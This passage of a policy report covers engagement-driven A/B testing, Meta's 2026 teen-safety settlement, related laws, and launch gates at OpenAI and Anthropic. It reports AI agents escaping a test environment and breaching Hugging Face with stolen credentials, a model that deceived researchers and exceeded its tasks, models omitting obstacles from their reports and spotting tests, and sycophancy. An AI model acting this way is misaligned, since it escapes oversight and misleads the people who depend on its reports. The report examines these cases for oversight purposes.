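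### Mosseri's defence and the change of default

Mosseri testified that Take a Break "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". He objected to the focus on one feature when Instagram had launched many, and said there were "no silver bullets" for problematic use. Several weak tools could in principle add up to meaningful protection. Another of those tools, Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, did better than Take a Break, reaching 8.7% adoption according to figures shown at the trial.

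Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if such tools were not on by default. He said he did not know whether adoption had since risen. According to MLex, the judge asked with evident disbelief how the person in charge could not know.

In late 2024, Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which turn on Take a Break by default. Mosseri said that this made the earlier low uptake "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, replied that the change came after the states sued in 2023. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* (2026) says this sequence summarizes the states' argument that Meta launched the effective version only under legal pressure.

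The timing is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it. Companies improve features over several years, and Teen Accounts included many other restrictions. But Instagram's staff had known about the low adoption since at least 2022, and the company eventually made the change they proposed then. If Volichenko's account is right, Instagram already knew how to raise adoption but only later became willing to accept the risk to its metrics.

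The new default greatly increased the reminder's reach. Meta said in 2025 that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on. That is partly because anyone under 16 needs a parent's consent to turn them off. Like the 90% in the 2021 post, the figure counts people who have the restrictions, not people who act on them. A teenager can still dismiss the reminder and keep scrolling.

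### Why the weaker version gets through

For a feature that affects each person separately, the change in a company's metric is roughly

change in the metric = share of users who have the feature × average effect on each of them

Suppose a break reminder cuts time on the app by 5% for each teenager who has it. If it is opt-in and 1.8% of teenagers turn it on, total teenage time falls by 0.09%. If it is on by default and 97% keep it, the total falls by 4.9%. In the Daisy experiment, the margin of error on teenagers' time was 0.49%, so a test of that precision would miss the 0.09% loss but easily detect the 4.9% loss. A guardrail with a 0.5% margin would allow the opt-in version but block the default.

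At the adoption rate Volichenko measured, the feature could hardly have affected the metric. Even if the 0.165% of teenagers who took the break had been average users and had quit Instagram permanently, the total time teenagers spent on it would have fallen by only 0.165%, about a third of that margin of error.

A team that tests several versions and keeps whichever one doesn't lower usage will tend to keep one that few people use or that people can easily ignore. This defeats the purpose of a feature meant to reduce excessive use, because any success would show up as less time spent. Project Daisy was different in principle, since hiding like counts could reduce social comparison without reducing use. It may have come close to doing so among teenagers, but the measured losses across all users and in revenue still counted against it.

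A feature can go largely unused without anyone wanting it to fail, and the result is the same for a teenager who never finds the setting. Béjar's phrase "designed to fail" and the school districts' allegation both imply intent, and a court would need stronger evidence for that than low adoption. Volichenko's testimony supports the more limited conclusion that leaders understood a default would reach many more teenagers and refused it because they expected use to fall.

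OpenAI shows ChatGPT's break reminder without asking users to turn it on, so low adoption is not a problem. However, users can dismiss the reminder, as they could Instagram's.

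## Court orders and laws that govern testing and defaults

On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in Oakland entered a consent judgment that requires Meta, by default, to hide like counts from American teenagers and interrupt their long sessions. A consent judgment is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, so the court can punish a company for breaking it. This one covers Instagram and Facebook but not Meta's AI chatbots, and it restricts how Meta may change and test its protections. Laws in Minnesota, the European Union and the United Kingdom also apply to product tests and launches, in different ways, and California and New York have laws specifically for companion chatbots.

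### Defaults that only a parent can loosen

Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. Every state joined except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas settled separately, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the combined cost of the two settlements at about $18 billion.

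The main defaults for users under 18 appear in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and in a longer analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

| Protection | Default |
|---|---|
| Like counts | Hidden on teenagers' own posts and on other people's |
| Daily limit | Two hours in total across Instagram and Facebook |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 am, no push notifications from 10 pm to 7 am |
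| School hours | No push notifications from 8 am to 3 pm on weekdays, 15 August to 15 June |
| Pauses | After 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, with a notice every 15 minutes of continuous use |

Direct messages are exempt from the two-hour daily limit, the night block and the school-hours rule. Videos and audio at least 22 minutes long don't count towards the daily limit.

Teenagers cannot loosen these settings themselves. A parent who has linked their account to the teenager's through a tool called Parental Supervision can loosen them, but needs the teenager's agreement to make them stricter. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. Nearly all teenagers would therefore start with the full restrictions.

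Enrolment will probably rise, because a teenager who wants a third hour now has a reason to ask a parent to sign up. Meta could report this as a success for parental supervision even if most new parents joined to lift the limit. The judgment partly guards against this, because Meta may not "preselect, recommend, or encourage" settings looser than the defaults when parents enrol.

An engagement guardrail would have blocked the daily limit. If eight teenagers use the apps for an hour a day and two use them for four hours, a two-hour limit cuts their combined daily use from 16 hours to 12. That 25% fall is 50 times the 0.5% margin in the earlier examples. The judgment requires Meta to accept that loss.

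### Judging a change by how well it protects

Two parts of the judgment concern protections that Meta will keep adjusting. Section II.E covers unsuitable content, and Section II.F covers harmful experiences such as contact from suspicious adults. Sections II.E.2 and II.F.2 require Meta to keep these protections "at least as effective", so it can replace a content filter, but not with a less effective one.

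In an ordinary A/B test, a looser filter could win by raising time spent. Under the judgment, Meta has to compare how well the two filters protect teenagers, and extra time spent cannot make up for weaker protection. The judgment also shifts the burden of proof. Before, a team that wanted to launch a break reminder had to show that it helped enough people to justify the lost usage. Now teams have to show that relaxing one of these protections will do no harm.

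The judgment requires Meta to regularly measure how many teenagers encounter unsuitable content and harmful experiences, which provides a natural metric. But the phrase "at least as effective" does not specify which statistical test to use. Suppose 2% of teenagers see something unsuitable in a given week, and a new filter would raise that to 2.1%. With 100,000 teenagers in each group, a test for whether the new filter is worse would miss the difference about 65% of the time, and Meta could treat the result as evidence that the new filter was just as good.

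A non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1 percentage points would pass the worse filter only 2.5% of the time, but with groups of that size it would pass an equally good filter only 36% of the time. Meta would need about 307,000 teenagers per group to raise the 36% to 80%. Instagram has enough teenage users for that, so lack of data would be a poor reason to use the permissive test.

Comparing each new filter with the protection in place in August 2026, as well as with the previous filter, would stop small losses from adding up.

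### Tests that switch a protection off

Sections II.E.2 and II.F.2 also allow "reasonable, limited duration tests", and the independent auditor that the judgment creates can examine tests that suspend a protection. The exception is justified because a ban on such tests would force people to guess which protections are worth keeping.

But a series of short tests could leave many teenagers without a protection at some point. If Meta ran a new test every month for a year, each on a different 5% of teenagers, 95% would have the protection at any given time, but 60% would lose it for a month during the year. An auditor who reviewed each test separately might find all of them reasonable, so the total number of teenagers affected matters too.

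A limited test can show how a filter affects what teenagers see, because that should change within days. If such a test found no change in eating disorders or sleep, that would be weak evidence that a protection has no effect on them.

### What the auditor can do

Section III lets the auditor establish or approve the metrics and methods for evaluating Meta's compliance. How much the words "at least as effective" require of Meta could depend on the auditor, who can insist on a strict test and a sensible margin. In 2021 Meta chose its own measure of Take a Break's success, the share of teenagers who kept the reminder on after setting it. An auditor could require Meta to report how many teenagers had the reminder and how many took the break.

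The auditor can also see Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications, and can question its staff. With that access, an auditor in 2022 could have found the adoption figures that George Volichenko's team measured. The auditor can also take concerns to the states, according to the California Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The public will see only non-confidential summaries.

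The states expect the auditor to check results as well as compliance. *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*, from the Maryland Attorney General's office, says the auditor and the states will regularly assess the "implementation and efficacy" of the features. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that oversight will work only if the metrics cover both, and says it is still unclear whether the auditor will have enough access and independence. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers also consider the auditor key to the settlement, though nobody thinks the arrangement is perfect.

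The auditor has less power over the pauses at 60 and 90 minutes. Under the judgment, the pauses are meant to reduce "excessive, mindless, or unintended" use, so a pause that leads more teenagers to stop serves that purpose. The auditor receives data on how teenagers respond and can recommend changes, but the recommendations are not binding and Meta has discretion over any redesign. Suppose Meta tests two designs, and 2% of teenagers stop after seeing the first and 10% after the second. The auditor could recommend the second, but Meta could keep the first and lose less usage.

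Instagram users allegedly dismissed most of the old Take a Break reminders, so Meta's discretion here is a weakness. The daily limit makes it less serious, because a teenager who ignores every pause still has to stop scrolling after two hours.

### When the limits expire

Most of the judgment lasts ten years, but the daily and night limits expire after five unless Meta's rivals adopt stricter ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the audit also runs for five years. Unless someone extends the audit, it will end before Meta's duty to keep protections "at least as effective" does, and the states will then have to find violations themselves.

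If the rivals adopt similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block expands to cover 10 pm to 7 am. Meta names TikTok and YouTube as the companies that must act, while the Knight-Georgetown Institute also lists Snap. Meta says about $5.3 billion of its payments depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting the limits and making matching payments.

Meta, which has an obvious commercial interest here, argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If that is right, a limit on Meta alone would reduce use of its apps by much more than it reduced teenagers' total screen time. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, makes the related point that holding competitors to matching rules would reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage. The same argument applies to a chatbot company that fears losing users to a less restrictive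 rival.

The rivals were not parties to the case, so it is uncertain whether they will agree. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely they were to agree, and that the parties pointed to state lawsuits and proposed legislation against the other companies. She called the settlement "an excellent way to resolve these issues" and entered the judgment the same day.

It is too early to judge how well Meta is complying. PPC Land reports that the first payment was due by 26 September 2026, 30 days after the judgment took effect. On that schedule, Meta has until late December to offer teenagers a feed without personalised recommendations, and until late August 2027 to introduce its full age-checking system.

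### Teenagers whom Meta takes for adults

All the defaults depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. The judgment therefore limits how often Meta's age checks may mistake a minor for an adult. For methods that Meta buys from other companies, the maximum after one year is 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For Meta's own methods, the maximums are 7% and 14% after one year, then 5% and 10% after two.

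Even if Meta meets the final standard, up to 10% of older teenagers could get an adult account with none of the defaults. The real number could be higher, because the limits exclude people who cheat the age check. To catch them, the judgment separately requires Meta to look for adult accounts whose behaviour suggests a teenage owner.

These errors could also make a protection look better than it is. Suppose that in a week, 2% of teenagers with correctly labelled accounts see unsuitable content, and 10% of those with adult accounts do. If a tenth of teenagers have adult accounts, 2.8% of all teenagers see such content (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%), but an auditor who measured only the accounts labelled as teenage would report 2%. The Center for Digital Democracy welcomes the new limits but wants outside experts to examine the systems used to identify children and to check whether each feature is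 on.

### Objections to the settlement

EFF objects to the age checks themselves, which it regards as a threat to everyone's anonymity and privacy. Meta must apply at least one check to every user in the participating states, including adults. The judgment does not limit how many adults Meta may wrongly treat as teenagers, and those adults can only appeal.

Its second complaint is that the settlement gives control to parents instead of teenagers. A parent who enrols can see the names of their child's contacts, including people who message the child, and is told when the child repeatedly searches for content about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This could help a worried parent but endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive. The time limits also apply to teenagers who use social media for research or activism. Gonzalez Rogers similarly asked what would happen to teenagers whose parents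 could not or would not supervise them.

EFF would prefer to give people of all ages time limits and pauses as tools they control. Evidence from Instagram suggests that few teenagers would turn them on. But Meta could have turned the protections on by default and let teenagers turn them off. When Instagram hid like counts by default, far more people kept them hidden than chose to hide them in the opt-in version. This approach would have preserved much more of teenagers' freedom while still reaching many who would never look for the setting. It would have done less for the heavy users who most wanted the limit gone.

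The group's third objection concerns the audit. To show that its protections work, Meta has to collect and analyse more information about teenagers, including how they respond to pauses and what harmful experiences they have. This is a drawback of judging features by their protective effect, since measuring harm requires looking for it. Random samples would limit the intrusion, although the filter test described above would still need more than 600,000 teenagers. EFF also fears that state officials will use their enforcement of the content rules to keep teenagers away from information about sexual health and abortion.

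Child-safety groups have the opposite objection. The 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* criticises the settlement for relying on access restrictions and optional features rather than changing the design that drives engagement. Meta can keep a personalised feed as the default if it reminds teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological one. So within the two-hour limit, Meta can keep choosing ranking changes by how much they raise engagement, as long as its content and contact protections don't get weaker.

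A chronological default would not necessarily have been better. On Facebook, a chronological feed showed people a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute says the optional version in the EU has not measurably improved young people's well-being. A requirement to rank teenagers' feeds by quality, or by what teenagers say they value, might have been more useful. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) says that Meta's underlying data practices still need to be addressed after the deal.

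### New Mexico's separate order

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had pursued its own case. On 6 August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) issued a judgment against Meta for public nuisance, a claim about harm to the community as a whole. The order covers Meta's AI chatbot features as well as its social networks, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

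Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* reports that Meta must hide like counts from users under 18 and limit their use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. That is 50% more than the 60 hours the multistate limit allows in a 30-day month. A monthly limit also does less to prevent long sessions, since a teenager could use the apps nine hours a day for ten days before reaching it. As in the multistate settlement, teenagers need a parent's consent to change the defaults.

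Fortune reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the multistate deal weaker than his state's order. The deal is weaker on chatbots, but Swift cites its independent auditor as an enforcement tool that New Mexico could not get. Without an auditor, a state will have more difficulty learning whether a protection still works after Meta changes it.

### Minnesota's duty to publish experiments

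Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which took effect in July 2025, requires social media platforms to publish information about product experiments on 1,000 or more users. A platform must describe the versions it tested and report how each affected people's exposure to, or engagement with, posts that users consider high or low quality, posts that match or conflict with users' stated preferences, and posts that break the platform's rules.

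Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment, after which the company chose a weaker version, is close to the kind of test the law is meant to cover. A law like Minnesota's would probably have required Facebook to publish how each version affected exposure to posts that users called bad. Outsiders could then have seen that Facebook had tested a more protective version and not released it.

They might not have learned why the platform chose the weaker version, because the required results concern content and the platform would not have to publish the drop in sessions that led to its choice. Project Daisy's main benefit was that young people compared their likes less, which is a change in how they felt rather than in the quality of the posts they saw. Publishing only the content results would also have left out that benefit and the loss of advertising revenue.

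Disclosure rules could also discourage good research. If a company has to publish a result only when it knows which posts users consider low quality, it can reduce its exposure by not asking them. Also requiring companies to run certain measurements, as the Meta judgment does, would remove that incentive.

The law may be vulnerable under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. That ruling doesn't bind courts in Minnesota, and the state could argue that reporting the result of an experiment is closer to disclosing a fact about a product than to stating an opinion about controversial speech.

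The Minnesota duty applies to services where people share content with one another. A chatbot that talks privately with one person would generally fall outside it, so OpenAI would not have had to publish its A/B test of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. A similar law for chatbots would need different metrics, such as how often each version encouraged false beliefs or discouraged people from seeking help.

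### Risk assessment before a change

The EU's Digital Services Act applies earlier in the process than Minnesota's law. Under Article 34, very large online platforms and search engines must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and also before deploying functions likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must cover harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks it finds.

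The European Commission used this rule against TikTok in 2024. That April, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. An A/B test of such a scheme would almost certainly show people watching more, because they earned rewards for watching.

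On 22 April, the Commission opened a formal case and threatened to suspend the rewards. It suspected that TikTok had launched them without properly assessing the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok said the rewards were for adults only, but the Commission doubted that its age checks were effective. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. In August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal.

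The case took 105 days, whereas American states spent years suing Meta. It was quicker partly because the programme was new and TikTok could remove it without rebuilding the main app. The Commission closed the case without ruling that TikTok had broken the law, so it did not decide how thorough an assessment must be or how much evidence from A/B tests it should contain.

In February 2026 the Commission went further and issued a preliminary finding against the main TikTok app over its addictive design. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools inadequate partly because people could easily dismiss them. The finding is not final, and the company can contest it, but a regulator has now judged a break reminder by whether it reduces a risk. The old Take a Break would have struggled to meet that standard.

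The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar rule with broader wording. Before making "any significant change" to the design or operation of a service, a company must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must do the same for content harmful to children. That assessment must also consider features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives videos that play automatically as an example. The company must therefore examine higher engagement, which an ordinary A/B test would count as a success, as a possible source of risk.

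The difference in wording could matter for safety features. The EU's pre-launch rule applies to "deploying functionalities", which describes TikTok's rewards well but less clearly includes removing a protection. A company that removed one might still breach its separate duty to reduce risks. The British rule covers any significant change, so it should apply directly when a company weakens a filter or makes a reminder easier to dismiss.

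Neither law says at what point an A/B test becomes a launch that needs an assessment. A test on 1% of a service with 100 million users exposes a million people to the change. But a large company runs thousands of tests, and requiring a full assessment for each would produce so much paperwork that the serious risks would be hard to spot. A sensible rule would depend on what the change could do to people as well as how many people see it.

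### Which of these laws reach chatbots

The EU's rules for very large services apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules are easier to apply to a chatbot that is part of a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok, partly to determine whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions before deploying them. A separate chatbot app would need its own designation, most plausibly as a search engine if it searches the web.

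Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search multiple websites and services where users share chatbots they have made, as Character.AI's users do. It was not written for chatbots that only hold private conversations. In February 2026, the government said it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not directly address the flattery or dependence that worried people about GPT-4o, because a chatbot can flatter users and encourage them to depend on it without producing anything illegal.

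California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that could include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. It excludes customer-service bots and some video game characters. Companies must have and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

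When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default display a reminder at least every three hours of continuing conversation. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human. A company cannot remove it even if an A/B test shows that it lowers usage. But the law does not require a reminder in conversations shorter than three hours, and it does not require the reminder to change what users do. The reminder must be clear and conspicuous, though a company could still test several wordings that meet this standard and keep the one that leads the fewest teenagers to take a break.

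From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure will be hard to interpret because it could rise if a chatbot got better at recognising distress or if more of its users were distressed. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the state.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. The reminder is for adults as well as minors, but it doesn't have to suggest a break.

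An early version of California's bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. A company can therefore still choose a companion's replies by how long they keep people talking, as Chai did, if it follows the law's rules on crises, disclosure and minors.

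## Safety approval outside the A/B test at OpenAI and Anthropic

The laws on companion chatbots leave most decisions about tone and flattery to the chatbots' makers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have launch gates, requirements that a model must meet before release regardless of its A/B test results. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's gates stopped the release of a model that had deceived its testers and exceeded its instructions. Both companies also test for sycophancy, but neither has published a score at which it would hold a model back.

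### What OpenAI's gates cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with the most severe risks. The April 2025 version tracks whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

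A flattering chatbot could pass all of these checks. The framework had also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category nine days before it began rolling out HH. The category covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs, so testing for it might not have detected a model that reinforced beliefs they already had.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company then added another approval step, alignment evaluations, which could block a model before most staff were allowed to use it. These evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including whether it obeys restrictions and is honest about failed work.

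OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's protections by stage. Researchers contain a new model in an isolated environment, staff test its alignment and monitor it during internal use, and further safeguards against misuse and misalignment apply after public release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for handling the most serious risks.

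### Whether sycophancy or emotional reliance can block a release

OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to test for sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, published that August, lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, where lower is better. In early measurements of real ChatGPT answers, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

In October 2025 OpenAI added a test of emotional reliance, in which an AI grader checks whether a model's replies break the company's policy on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI said this would become part of its standard testing for future models. The test can catch a reply that tells someone they need no other friends, but it doesn't measure whether a person who receives only acceptable replies becomes dependent anyway.

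In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s. It also wrote that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. In OpenAI's published contents list for the card, the chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment include a heading for mental health but none for sycophancy.

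A routine test is a gate only if a bad result stops the launch. OpenAI writes that it runs its safety evaluations on the bare model to make sure the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but its description of them gives no pass mark. It mostly compares each model with earlier ones. In tests that combined text with images, for example, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, and OpenAI noted that the drop was not statistically significant.

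That is an inferiority test, and such tests often miss real declines when the sample is small. If a model's true rate of safe replies fell from 95% to 94%, an evaluation with 500 prompts would show a statistically significant drop only about one time in ten.

OpenAI also promised in 2025 to treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch. There is no public case of sycophancy or emotional reliance stopping one since then, which could mean that recent models were good enough or that the launch check is weak.

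Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which applies to severe risks, a staff Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision, which a board committee can review. These roles may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI has not said publicly who gives the separate approval of a model's behaviour that it promised after HH, or whether that person is also responsible for ChatGPT's growth.

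### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

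On 28 September, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The two are hard to separate because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it also keeps trying when the obstacle is a permission it doesn't have.

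Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. The decision applied only to that model. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows that the company released two others from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's summary of the tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, argues that equal scores are a bad sign because stronger models are used for harder work and are better at spotting tests.

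Without public scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on it, or whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 had become worse at one kind of honesty, reporting obstacles, but still released it. But whatever happened in the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra was enough to stop that model's launch.

The September decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a commercially valuable release after bad safety results. It offers little evidence about user welfare, because the reported faults were deception and unauthorised action. None of the accounts mentions flattery, dependence or distress, and none describes a favourable A/B test that safety staff overruled.

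These faults are also bad for business. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 as "a new standard for professional work", and a company that uses an agent to manage its files will not want one that lies about them. The Hugging Face break-in had just shown how publicly such a fault could embarrass OpenAI. A chatbot that flatters lonely people, by contrast, may raise usage for a long time before anyone complains. OpenAI's retreat from adult mode was closer to a decision about welfare, but advisers, staff and investors brought it about, and the company has not described a test that the feature failed.

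### Anthropic's stated policy on engagement

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from them. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. People return to such a person because they benefit from it, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks Claude for code may not want to learn to write it. But if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also help them find support elsewhere.

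Anthropic's standard is stricter than OpenAI's argument that people come back to a useful tool, because it depends on why they come back. It is also harder to measure, and Anthropic has not published a metric for it or said that a release depends on one.

In *Claude is a space to think* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertisements. One reason it gave was that advertising would encourage the company to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic did not rule out changing the policy, but said it would explain why if it did.

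### How Anthropic tests for sycophancy

Anthropic described its tests in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025). In one, an AI model plays a user in a many-turn conversation, and another model grades Claude's responses. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

In a second, harder test, Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations in which older models had already been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. A model that rarely starts flattering people can evidently still fail to stop once flattery has begun, which matters for the long conversations in which people have become deluded.

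Anthropic attributed the differences partly to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. OpenAI faced the same choice when people called GPT-5 cold. Anthropic published the unflattering score and its reason for accepting it, which lets readers disagree with the decision. But Anthropic still released Opus 4.5, so at that time it weighed a poor score on the test without making a good one a requirement for release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does set conditions on developing and releasing models, but it concerns catastrophic risks.

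Little is public about how Anthropic uses A/B tests. In 2025 it disclosed in its documentation that Claude Code, its programming tool, sent data on speed, reliability and usage patterns to Statsig, the testing platform that OpenAI later bought. That makes product experiments likely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic tested different versions of Claude's character on users or chose between them by how often users returned. Anthropic also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and research on Claude.ai found that people rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average. If those ratings influence training or release decisions, Anthropic faces the same danger as OpenAI did with HH.

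### How far business revenue makes restraint cheaper

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and so loses less when a safety feature makes its consumer chatbot less popular. The fall in total revenue is roughly

loss = share of revenue from consumers × fall in consumer revenue

If a less flattering tone reduced consumer revenue by 2%, a company that gets 20% of its revenue from consumers would lose 0.4% of its total revenue, while one that gets 70% from them would lose 1.4%. A feature that affects only emotional conversations would cost Anthropic even less. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), published by Anthropic, reported that such conversations made up 2.9% of use on Claude.ai, and that companionship and role-play together accounted for less than 0.5%.

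However, business customers also create pressures. They often pay by the amount of text a model processes, so Anthropic earns more when they use Claude more. Some build chatbots for the public and run their own A/B tests, and if users prefer a more flattering model, these customers may buy one from a competitor. The managers of Anthropic's consumer app may also have targets for user growth, and a 2% loss of users would make those targets harder to meet, whatever the company earns elsewhere.

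Business revenue therefore makes restraint easier for a company to afford, but doesn't require it. The same is true of OpenAI as it sells more to companies, though it now also has advertising to protect.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

In 2026 both companies gave outsiders a larger role in checking their models. Early in the year METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it their most capable models and non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR wrote each company a private report, and that the companies decided which non-public details could appear in the public one.

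The later arrangements give assessors more freedom. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and compared the assessors to the examiners regulators place inside banks. OpenAI announced its own agreement in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
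| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic's agreement looks stronger as written, but it covers only one organisation, and the company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's covers four organisations, which makes it less likely that all of them would miss the same problem. The difference in redaction would matter a lot for product experiments. A company could plausibly call a model's effect on daily returns confidential business information, and outsiders would most need that number to judge a decision like the release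 of HH.

There is no public sign that any of these assessors is allowed to examine A/B tests, and their past work has covered other subjects. Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, hidden scheming and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. METR's staff at Anthropic are the most likely to come across a product experiment because their access is similar to an employee's, but many employees never see the data behind a launch. The court-appointed auditor at Meta, by contrast, can demand raw data on whether specific protections work.

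An assessor could check for the problem that HH exposed without reviewing thousands of experiments. It could ask the company for a list of launches in the past year that a tester or safety researcher had objected to, with the test results and the reason for going ahead with each. A company that releases a few dozen models a year could produce that list quickly if it already keeps one.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

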